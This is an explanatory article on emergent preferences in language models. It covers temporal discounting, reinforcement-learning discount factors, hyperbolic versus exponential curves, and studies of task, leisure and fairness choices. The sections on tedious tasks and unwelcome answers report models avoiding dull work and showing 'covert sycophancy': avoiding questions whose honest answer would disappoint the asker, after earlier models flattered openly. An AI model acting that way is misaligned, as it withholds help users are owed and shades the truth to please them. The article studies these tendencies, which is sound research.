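# Emergent preferences in AI models: temporal discounting and other values no one trained for

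## How models are trained and what discounting is

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. Their developers train them toward a few explicit goals, such as predicting text, giving answers that people rate highly and solving problems correctly. Researchers who ask trained models to choose between outcomes often find preferences that no developer set out to train. The best-studied example is temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer it is delayed.

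Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for discounting by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum later. The delay ran from one month to 60, and the later sum from $500 to $30,000. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the later sum worth as much to it as $1,000 now grew with the delay, along much the same hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to people. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models facing similar choices showed no regular trade-off between delay and extra money. Discounting is puzzling where it does appear, because a language model has no bills to pay and never gets to spend the $1,000, and no one set out to teach it to want money early.

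Reinforcement learning, a method developers use in the later stages of training, has a setting called the discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. This setting is not a plausible source of models' impatience, given what it does and the value developers usually give it.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with prediction. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For each token the objective contains one term,

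log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

and training pushes the sum of these terms up. Every token carries the same weight, and it makes no difference what the text recommends. If a novel follows an heir who spends a fortune in a week, and a pension brochure urges its readers to save for forty years, the model does well by predicting both. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

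Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with more training on prediction, using curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

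In training on human preferences, the reward comes indirectly from people. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a contractor would prefer. The reward model then scored new responses from the language model, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. While collecting the training data, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness.

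None of this training is designed to make a model prefer money sooner, but it may affect that preference indirectly. A contractor who likes prudent financial advice will rank prudent answers higher, and the reward model will learn to score them higher. But the reward model's scores for answers are different from the trained model's own ranking of outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating the two.

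For tasks with checkable answers, a simple rule can replace the human judge. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained openly available base models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. The model made 64 attempts at each problem. An attempt received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no credit for style or format. Developers can similarly reward code that passes its tests.

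### Reward, episode and discount factor

Reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes. For a language model, an episode is normally one complete response, which ends at a special token or a maximum length. For agents, which act over many turns, an episode can include a whole exchange with a tool or a game.

At each step, training needs a measure of how well things go from there on. This is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, each weighted by its distance:

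G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ is the reward at the step after that, and so on. Gamma (γ) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 10 percent less with each step of delay, and at γ = 1, delay makes no difference.

Classical reinforcement learning often needs a gamma below 1 because some tasks never end. In those tasks, the undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, and "maximize the return" then becomes meaningless. Elsewhere in the field, researchers mostly choose gamma for computational convenience, according to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026). A language model's response ends, so the sum stays finite without a discount.

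In Hu and colleagues' setup, the only reward arrives at the end of the response. The return for a correct response of T tokens, counted from the first token, is therefore γ to the power T − 1. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer would be worth about 0.82 if it were 200 tokens long and about 0.37 if it were 1,000. With γ = 1, both would be worth 1.

In practice, developers nearly always set the discount factor, γ, to 1. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI applied no discount when training InstructGPT. Hu and colleagues also found that a γ of 1 worked best, although they note that traditional reinforcement learning would usually consider it a poor choice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that nearly all training frameworks for language models use 1 and that researchers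 rarely explore other values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the setting common and attributes it to the shortness of the episodes, while *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) says the reason is to avoid penalizing long responses. The main experiments in *TPPO* (October 2026) still use 1. All of this evidence comes from published recipes, and companies do not always disclose the settings behind their commercial models.

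The exceptions show what a lower gamma does to a language model. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with gamma below 1 gave shorter responses and were on average as accurate as undiscounted ones, though lowering gamma too far could reduce accuracy. In *GEM* (2025), a small model learned to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. Lower values of gamma pushed it toward halving the range every time, a strategy that takes between five and six guesses. The behavior closest to everyday impatience appeared in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). When the researchers lowered gamma on the reward for correct answers, the model switched approaches more often and quickly dropped any that did not seem to lead straight to a solution.

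All three effects concern tokens or turns, not months. Suppose a model must reply with a single letter, A for $1,000 now or B for $1,500 in a year. Either reply is one token long, so the episode ends at the same point whichever letter the model picks. The year exists only in the wording of the question, and the model never receives the money, so no value of gamma would discount the $1,500.

Gamma sets the weight on later rewards during training, which is different from a model's preference for receiving money sooner. A model trained at γ = 1 may still discount dollars steeply, and we can't infer the gamma used in training from the fact that a model discounts dollars. Training a model to finish quickly could conceivably also make it prefer money sooner, but that is a separate hypothesis about generalization and would need its own evidence. At the usual setting of γ = 1, gamma gives the model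 no incentive to finish quickly.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

In economics, an intertemporal choice is a decision between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The standard model multiplies each amount by a weight that falls with delay and predicts that the chooser will take the option with the larger product. The most important feature of the model is how the weight falls as the delay grows. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies the same method to a large language model.

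Under exponential discounting, the value now of an amount A after a delay D is

V = A × δᴰ

where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each additional month removes the same fraction of whatever value is left. Bank interest works this way in reverse.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the value is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k is the discount rate. A larger k means more impatience, and the number is meaningless without its unit, since 0.1 per month is only about 0.0033 per day. With k = 0.1 per month, a sum loses half its value after ten months. The loss is uneven. Value falls at a rate of 10 percent a month at the start, about 4.5 percent a month after a year and just under 3 percent a month after two years. The curve is steep close to the present and flat far away from it.

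That unevenness can reverse a choice. Someone with k = 0.1 per month who is offered $1,000 now or $1,500 in 12 months values the later sum at 1,500 / 2.2, or $682, and so chooses the $1,000. If both dates are 24 months further away, the $1,000 is worth 1,000 / 3.4, or $294, and the $1,500 is worth 1,500 / 4.6, or $326, so the same person chooses the $1,500, even though the amounts and the 12-month gap between them have not changed. The table compares these values with those of an exponential discounter with δ of about 0.936 per month, chosen so that both people value the $1,500 identically at a delay of 12 months.

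| Discounter | Options | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | now or in 12 months | $1,000 | $682 | $1,000 |
| Hyperbolic | in 24 or 36 months | $294 | $326 | $1,500 |
| Exponential | now or in 12 months | $1,000 | $682 | $1,000 |
| Exponential | in 24 or 36 months | $207 | $141 | $1,000 |

The exponential discounter never switches, and a line of algebra shows why. If the $1,000 arrives after t months and the $1,500 after t + 12, the ratio of the later sum's value to the earlier one's is

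(1,500 × δᵗ⁺¹²) / (1,000 × δᵗ) = 1.5 × δ¹²

and t has dropped out. Whichever option wins today wins at every distance. For the hyperbolic discounter the corresponding ratio is 1.5 × (1 + kt) / (1 + kt + 12k), which rises as t grows. With k = 0.1 it passes 1 at t = 14 months. Seen from further away than that, waiting looks better. From any closer, the $1,000 does.

Both formulas describe choices but not the reasons for them. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will ever happen, and reserve "time preference" for wanting the enjoyment itself sooner. Someone who takes $1,000 today because the payer may go bankrupt is discounting without being impatient. A language model's choice of a sooner reward is ambiguous in the same way.

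### How the idea developed for humans

Nineteenth-century economists explained saving and spending by many motives, including self-restraint, the wish to leave something to one's children, the pain of waiting and uncertainty about living long enough. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all of these into one number, the discount rate. His model discounts a person's well-being in each future period at that rate, which stays constant, and adds up the results. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, and he did not offer the model as a guide to how they should. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted it almost at once both to describe behavior and to guide it, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

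Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens when a person who has made the best possible plan is free to reconsider it later. He found that the person will generally abandon the plan, even if nothing unexpected has happened. When discounting depends on distance from the present, the only exception is a constant rate, which he called the harmony case. A person who discounts at a constant rate gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as when 1957 comes. Strotz distinguished valuing a particular date from valuing nearness. Someone who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is a birthday can weigh that date the same all year, whereas someone who values it more merely because it is getting closer will end up revising plans.

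In Strotz's account, people who notice this about themselves have two sensible responses. They can restrict their later choices in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or they can accept that they won't follow some plans and choose the best of those they will actually carry out.

Strotz had shown that discounting on any curve but the exponential would make people's plans inconsistent over time, but not which curve people follow. Psychology experiments on animals pointed to a hyperbola. In *Specious Reward*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (1975) based a theory of impulsiveness on a hyperbolic curve in which value is inversely proportional to delay. With this curve, a person who prefers a better, later reward in advance can temporarily switch to a worse one when it is close at hand. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur later proposed the version with 1 + kD in the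 denominator, which avoids an infinite value at zero delay.

Human data mostly fit hyperbolic discounting. In a 1981 study that Frederick and colleagues describe, Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Other experimenters found that both people and pigeons reverse their preferences as rewards get closer. A typical case is someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on time preference with a method that penalises formulas for flexibility. Hyperbolic discounting scored better than both the exponential formula and a more flexible formula that had fitted the data slightly better before the penalty.

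David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) brought the idea into mainstream economic modelling by simplifying it. Laibson gave the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. At his illustrative values of β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, moving a pleasure from today to the next period cuts its weight by about 40 percent, and each further period cuts it by only 1 percent. Someone with these weights plans to start saving next year, then makes the same plan when next year comes. Laibson used the model to explain why people might want assets that are hard to sell. Pensions and houses protect savings from their owner's later impulses, and more than two-thirds of American household assets in 1994 were illiquid. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie argued that the simplified version has trouble predicting how people resist temptation while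 paying full attention to it, which the original hyperbola can predict.

Some of the human evidence for hyperbolic discounting is weaker than it looks. Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month interval and separately about the three eight-month intervals that compose it. People discounted more over the three short intervals combined than over the long one, but their discount rate did not fall from the first eight months to the last. People may discount more when a period is divided into shorter intervals, which would look like hyperbolic discounting in the usual data. Frederick and colleagues also point out that the classic reversal studies asked people both questions on the same day, and hardly any researchers had waited 30 days and asked again.

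That gap matters because a hyperbolic curve can arise without any weakness of will. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that it can be a rational response to the risk that something will prevent someone from collecting the reward. Suppose a person cares only about whether the money will arrive and does not know how risky the wait is. If their uncertainty about the monthly risk has an exponential distribution with mean k, the overall probability that the reward survives for D months is exactly 1 / (1 + kD). On the day of the questions, this person answers just like the impatient one in the table. But 24 months without mishap are evidence that the risk is low. The $1,500, still 12 months off, is then worth about $1,109 to the cautious person and $682 to the impatient one, so the cautious person waits, as planned, while the impatient one takes the $1,000.

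This difference matters in practice for an agent that makes plans, because a plan helps only if the agent still endorses its choices when the time comes to act on them. An agent that discounts like the impatient person and holds a claim to $1,000 in 24 months would pay a small fee today to exchange it for $1,500 in 36 months. Two years later, it would pay another fee to change back. It would then have its original claim, less two fees, without anyone having deceived it. If it foresaw the second exchange, it would have a reason to prevent it by limiting what it can do later. A chatbot that answers one question and stops never reaches the second exchange, but a software agent that works on a project for weeks might. A set of hypothetical choices made in a single sitting cannot settle whether it would.

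## What makes a preference emergent

Researchers often call preferences such as models' impatience for money "emergent", but they use the word in several senses. It can mean that the developers did not intend the trait, that only larger models have it, or that the training objective does not explain it. A trait can be emergent in one sense but not in the others.

### Unintended, scale-dependent and unexplained

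The best-known definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 1 percent on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent. The ability depended on scale, but it was largely intended, since developers build larger models in the hope of better scores.

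The scale definition also depends on which models people compare. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) argues that the apparent jumps would probably become smooth curves if researchers tested more sizes in between. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) imagines a world with only large models. People there couldn't call the abilities emergent because they would never have seen small models fail, even though their large models would be the same as ours.

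OpenAI's models picked up an unintended habit from training. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. The habit then spread to responses where the personality was switched off.

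Before OpenAI's investigation, the goblins would have looked unexplained, so whether a trait is unexplained depends partly on how hard people have looked for its cause.

Whether a preference is emergent also depends on what counts as an explanation. On the strictest reading, a property is emergent only if nothing in the training data could have taught it. *Key Claims* points out that nobody can check this for commercial models, because their training data are secret. Even for open models, researchers cannot work out which training texts led to a given output. According to the paper, no known property meets the strict standard.

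Under a less demanding and more workable definition, an emergent preference is a stable tendency to choose one thing over another that no one deliberately trained and that the known training objectives do not readily explain. This definition combines the unintended and unexplained senses and leaves out scale. The label is provisional, because new findings about training can show that a preference doesn't qualify.

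### Capabilities, answering biases, trained traits and instructions

Some experimental results that look like emergent preferences reflect something else, such as a capability. Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that people call a model capable when it gives the known correct answer. When two goals conflict, there is no correct answer, so someone has to choose. For example, working out that $1,500 in a year is a 50 percent return on $1,000 takes a capability, but deciding whether to wait for it depends on a preference, so a model can do the arithmetic perfectly and still choose erratically.

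A bias in answering is a response to the form of a question rather than to what the options offer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large biases of this kind when they asked 20 models to choose between pairs of tasks. On a set of realistic job tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored whichever came first by a factor of 257. No one intended this bias, and no known objective readily explains it, but it isn't evidence of which jobs the model prefers. Bigger and better models are not especially prone to it, and models that reason before they answer had smaller biases on average. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options, estimated each model's bias and removed it from the preference scores.

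Trained traits are real preferences, but they are not emergent. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk by default. They then fine-tuned an open model, or trained it further, to have a specified risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched that target. Companies train values too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in a document called Claude's constitution. If one of these models prefers honest options to dishonest ones, the obvious explanation is that Anthropic trained it to.

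An instructed goal comes from the prompt and lasts only as long as the prompt applies. A model told to maximize profit tends to choose profitable options whatever it would otherwise prefer. Experimenters sometimes put such goals in their prompts, and their results then reflect the instructions as well as the model's preferences.

### Tedious tasks

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are emergent because training does not easily explain them. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two options, named its choice on the first line of its response and then started work on that option. They call the results revealed preferences because the models had to do what they chose.

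In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model 900 choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. The longer version always had twice as many items, and for most tasks the pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. The researchers then compared how often each model chose the shorter version of tedious and of creative tasks, matched for output length.

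Most models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap grew with capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap correlated at 0.83 with a standard index of capability. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which is weak evidence with so few models (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models tended to pick shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. In the other group, the more capable models differed mainly in picking shorter tedious tasks.

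This is not emergence with scale in the original sense, which requires a trait that small models lack. The gap rises gradually, and the models differ in data and training methods as well as size.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons to think that training does not explain the aversion to tedious work. Companies want to sell models that do such work, and training often rewards models for doing it. Post-training also aims to produce a helpful assistant, which should not avoid such work. The models also can't simply be saving tokens, because they would then avoid long creative tasks just as much.

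The best rival explanation is that the models are avoiding mistakes. A computer can check the answers to all three tedious tasks but to none of the creative ones. A model that gets each temperature right 99 percent of the time will complete a list of 80 without an error about 45 percent of the time, and a list of 160 only about 20 percent of the time. Training that rewards only fully correct answers could therefore teach a model to prefer the shorter list. A longer list of metaphors doesn't carry this risk. The prompt also told models not to show their working, which makes mistakes more likely.

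This explanation would fit the stronger trend among reasoning models if their developers trained them more heavily on checkable problems. It fits less well with their growing preference for long creative tasks and with some of Anthropic's results. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the company's tests on 3,600 invented tasks, reports that Claude Mythos Preview favored complex work and that its choices correlated more strongly with task difficulty than those of any other model tested. A model that mainly wanted to avoid errors should favor easy tasks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking models to copy out long lists, which is dull but almost impossible to get wrong.

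### "Leisure" questions

Wang and colleagues also asked what models prefer when they can do anything. Each model wrote 20 essays with complete freedom over topic and style. An annotator model labeled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. Llama 3.3 70B then read essays and wrote Quora-style questions that could have prompted them. For an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi, it wrote a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

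The researchers mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Every model picked one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. Nearly every model ranked leisure first, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models ranked product recommendations and ethical judgments low.

Wang and colleagues report the strength of these preferences in Elo points, a scale familiar from chess ratings. If one option scores d points more than another, the model picks it with probability

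1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 0 points means a 50 percent chance, 200 points means 76 percent and 600 points means 97 percent. The gap between a model's favorite and least favorite category was typically more than 600 points.

Many of the models preferred abstract reflection to fixing a computer, despite intensive training in coding. One might also expect models trained to be helpful to prefer questions that people actually ask. Wang and colleagues conclude that the preference for leisure has little to do with the rewards in post-training.

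However, a language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, and the instructions to make the leisure questions sound casual may not have removed every trace of machine style. The natural control would have been machine-written questions about troubleshooting or relationships, but the main comparison included none. Models may also favor questions they can answer with the kind of text they produce most readily. That would still be a stable disposition, but it would be misleading to call it a preference for leisure.

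The preference also seems to depend on the setting. When the researchers gave the models free time with a computer terminal and web access, the models no longer converged on the same contemplative themes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended toward mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

### Unwelcome answers

To find out which features of a question mattered, Wang and colleagues had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, such as the chance that the person asking would not welcome an honest answer. The statistical model estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column of the table shows some of these effects as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise equal question without it.

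| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

The aversion to unwelcome truths, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy, appeared in all 20 models. Earlier models flattered users openly, whereas these avoid questions that would force them to disappoint someone. The researchers argue that this runs against the aims of training, because a helpful and honest model would have no reason to avoid such questions.

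But they also suggest a cause in training. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training on human ratings can produce flattery. Developers then trained against obvious flattery, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this made the tendency less visible without removing it. If they are right, the aversion has an explanation even though no one intended it, much like the goblins.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main analysis, each model's own labels determined which questions counted as uncomfortable. A model might apply that label to questions it avoids for some other reason, such as caution about personal advice. Across all the features, scores based on each model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with scores based on the majority's labels, with especially large disagreements over uncomfortable truths. The aversion remained under the majority's labels.

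Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare base models, so they cannot say where any of these preferences came from. If a base model already tended to choose shorter lists of Roman numerals, the tendency probably came from its pretraining text. If the tendency appeared only after post-training, something in post-training caused it, whether or not the developers meant it to. The researchers have shown that many of the preferences have no obvious explanation, which is weaker than showing that training cannot explain them.

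### Equal splits

Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford found a different candidate for an emergent preference when they asked ten openly available models to divide a pot of money with another player (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, *What Do LLMs Want?*). The model offers the other player a share. It keeps the rest if the other player accepts and everything if the other player refuses, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Cook and colleagues call the choices revealed preferences, but use the term loosely, since no money changes hands.

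Most models offered something close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. To measure the dislike of unequal outcomes, the researchers fitted a standard formula for the value of an offer:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for keeping less than half. When the model offers less than half, offering one more percentage point costs it one point of money but reduces the penalty by 2α points, so an even split is best whenever α is above 0.5. The estimates of α ran from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to about 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Maverick, which was well below the threshold at about 0.17. Cook and colleagues take a comparable figure of about 0.42 from experiments with people.

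Reframing the problem changed some models' offers. In one version, someone has brought yen home from Japan and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount of p. If the acquaintance refuses, a currency service will pay full price. The arithmetic is the same as in the original game, so the most profitable discount is again zero. Both Llama 4 models now offered no discount. OLMo 2's average offer fell from about 53 percent to about 39 percent, and to about 17 percent when the researchers also asked for its reasons. Phi 4's average offer stayed close to 53 percent.

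Cook and colleagues conclude that the preference for fairness is malleable. That may be premature. A person who shares a windfall equally but sells currency at the market price is not being inconsistent, because sharing is customary only in the first situation.

It is harder to defend a model's answers changing when the wording changes only slightly. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44 percent when it played "Player A" against "Player B", but only about 16 percent when the prompt described a pot to be divided between "us". When the model instead advised Player A, it recommended offering about 1 percent. That version also reminded the model that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the model may have been following an instructed goal. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 received the same reminder and still recommended giving away half.

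Equal splits do not seem to require scale, since Llama 4 Scout was much more generous than its larger relative Maverick. They also have possible explanations. Cook and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to give answers that sound fair. The models have also learned from research on such games. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by citing offers that people commonly accept, although a refusal in this game would not have reduced its payoff.

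Ordinary text can influence a model's generosity too, without any reward for giving. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI. Some documents said that most users want to help others, and some that most want to exploit them. In a similar game, the copies trained on documents about helpful users gave more on average to an AI user, although results varied widely among the copies trained on documents about exploitative users.

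### Which senses apply to discounting

Temporal discounting is emergent in the sense that, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no one intended it. It is harder to say whether it depends on scale. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues had models play an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a job offer each day. Accepting an offer fixes the wage permanently, so a patient worker holds out for a good one. The researchers used the lowest wage a model would accept to calculate how much it discounted the future.

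Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer, and its choices yielded no meaningful discount factor. Most of the larger models had a clear minimum wage they would accept. But a small model may fail to follow the problem. The ability to choose consistently may grow with scale, and impatience may become measurable only as a result.

For the larger models, the implied discount factors mostly averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 per period. Even at 0.8, income ten periods away would count for only about 11 percent of its full value. But the prompt had told the models to maximize their total income and had given them the risk that it would end on any given day. A model that followed those instructions perfectly would discount only for that risk. A low discount factor could therefore come from impatience or from a failure of capability, in which the model misjudged how long to hold out.

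Cook and colleagues suspect that training makes models impatient. Users like direct answers with few follow-up questions, so training on their ratings may teach models to act quickly on limited information. If so, discounting would be an explained, though unintended, side effect of a known reward. The researchers did not test this idea. Until someone traces discounting to a particular part of training, it counts as an emergent preference in any model that discounts consistently.

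## How a discount rate is measured in a language model

A single choice reveals little about a discount rate. A model that takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year might have waited for $1,600, or it might have turned down even $30,000. Researchers therefore use titration, keeping one sum fixed and varying the other until the model's choice changes. The rest of the method isn't standardized. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that economic experiments on language models still lack established guidelines. The designs in use also differ in what they can detect.

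### From forced choices to an indifference point

Mazeika and colleagues kept the immediate sum at $1,000 and varied the later one. Their standard prompt describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, asks which the model would prefer and tells it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, so the model cannot abstain or call the options equal. Indifference therefore appears only statistically, as a later sum that the model picks half the time.

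The researchers sampled answers repeatedly with the options in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first. If such a model values two options equally, it might pick the later sum 70 percent of the time when that option comes first and 30 percent when it comes second, which correctly averages to 50 percent. A model that always answers A also averages 50 percent, but it does so at every sum and delay, so it has no indifference point.

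For each delay, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to the choices. A simple version is

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − M)))

where m is the later sum as a multiple of $1,000 and s sets how sharply the choices change as the sum grows. When m equals M, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so M is the indifference point. With M = 2.2 and s = 3, a model would pick the later sum 11 percent of the time at $1,500, 50 percent at $2,200 and 92 percent at $3,000.

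A logistic curve only rises or only falls, so fitting one assumes that a model willing to wait for $2,000 would also wait for $3,000. Some models violate that assumption. *Sparks of Rationality* instead fitted a surface that gives the probability of waiting at each combination of delay and percentage premium. The indifference points lie on the line where that probability is 50 percent. For most of the models, the surface rose and fell irregularly. On such a surface, the line can cross the same delay twice or miss it altogether, and then M has no clear meaning.

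Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent discount curves from their main analysis. That is reasonable for comparing the shapes of curves, but it means that their main results can't show how common discounting is among models in general.

### Fitting the curve

Suppose M is 2.2 at 12 months. Its reciprocal, 1/M, is the discount factor for that delay: a dollar in 12 months is worth about 45 cents now. (This has nothing to do with γ, the training setting of the same name.) The hyperbolic formula gives M = 1 + kD, so

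k = (M − 1) / D = 1.2 / 12 = 0.1 per month

The exponential formula gives M = e^(rD), where r is a constant rate, so

r = ln(M) / D = 0.788 / 12 = 0.066 per month

Both curves pass exactly through the one observation, and no amount of precision at 12 months could tell them apart. Other delays can.

| Delay | M, hyperbolic | M, exponential | 1/M, hyperbolic | 1/M, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
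| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 6 months | 1.60 | 1.48 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 12 months | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 24 months | 3.40 | 4.84 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 60 months | 7.00 | 51.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Within the first year, the two predictions differ by little more than $100 on a base of $1,000. At five years, the hyperbolic chooser wants $7,000 and the exponential chooser wants $51,500. Mazeika and colleagues fitted both formulas to the values of 1/M at all the delays and compared their mean absolute errors, the average distance between the curve and the points. Each formula has one adjustable number, so neither can fit better just by being more flexible.

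However, their offers stopped at 30 times the immediate sum. The exponential chooser in the table would demand more than that for delays beyond about 52 months. At 60 months it would refuse every offer, so the researchers would learn only that M is above 30. They could not distinguish a model that would have waited for $31,000 from one that would never wait. The loss is small on the scale of 1/M, because all the values they could not measure lie between 0 and 0.033. But dropping such delays from the fit leaves only the shorter ones, where the two curves are closer together.

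Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) avoided the ceiling in *LLM economicus* by using the opposite design. They fixed the later sum at $1,000, with delays from one month to 50 years, and varied the immediate sum between $0 and $1,000. The indifference point then has to fall within that range unless the model values the later money at more than its face value. At 60 months the hyperbolic chooser would switch at $143 and the exponential one at $19, though detecting the difference would require small steps near zero. Ross, Kim and Lo asked the model each question 100 times. Each model first had to pass a competence test by preferring some money to none and never valuing a reward more because it came later, and only three of nine passed.

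Fixing the later sum also keeps reward size from distorting the discount curve. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) notes that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. When the immediate sum is fixed, as in Mazeika and colleagues' design, the later sum at the indifference point grows with the delay. If models also discount large sums less steeply, their curves will flatten at long delays for that reason alone, and a model that discounts exponentially could look hyperbolic.

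Both designs also treat $2,200 as worth 2.2 times as much as $1,000. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, some of the apparent discounting comes from this diminishing value rather than from the delay. For example, if value grows with the square root of the amount, the same answer, M = 2.2, implies a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.45, and a k of 0.04 per month instead of 0.1.

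### The Kirby questionnaire and shorter lists

Psychologists often measure discounting with a ready-made test, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby, Petry and Bickel published in 1999. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The delays run from 7 to 186 days, and the later sums run from $25 to $85, grouped by size into three bands. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to the scoring program beezdiscounting, calls it the most widely used paper-and-pencil measure of discounting.

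Each item marks a threshold for k. Someone indifferent between the two options must have

k = (later sum / sooner sum − 1) / D

For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, the threshold is 0.00016 per day, and only an extremely patient person would wait. For $31 today or $85 in 7 days, it is 0.25 per day, and only an extremely impatient person would take the $31. The other items have thresholds in between. The items are ordered without any pattern in the sums, delays or thresholds, so a respondent can't just find a switching point and stick to it. To score the answers, researchers test candidate values of k and keep the one that agrees with the most choices. The share of choices that agree with that value is the consistency score.

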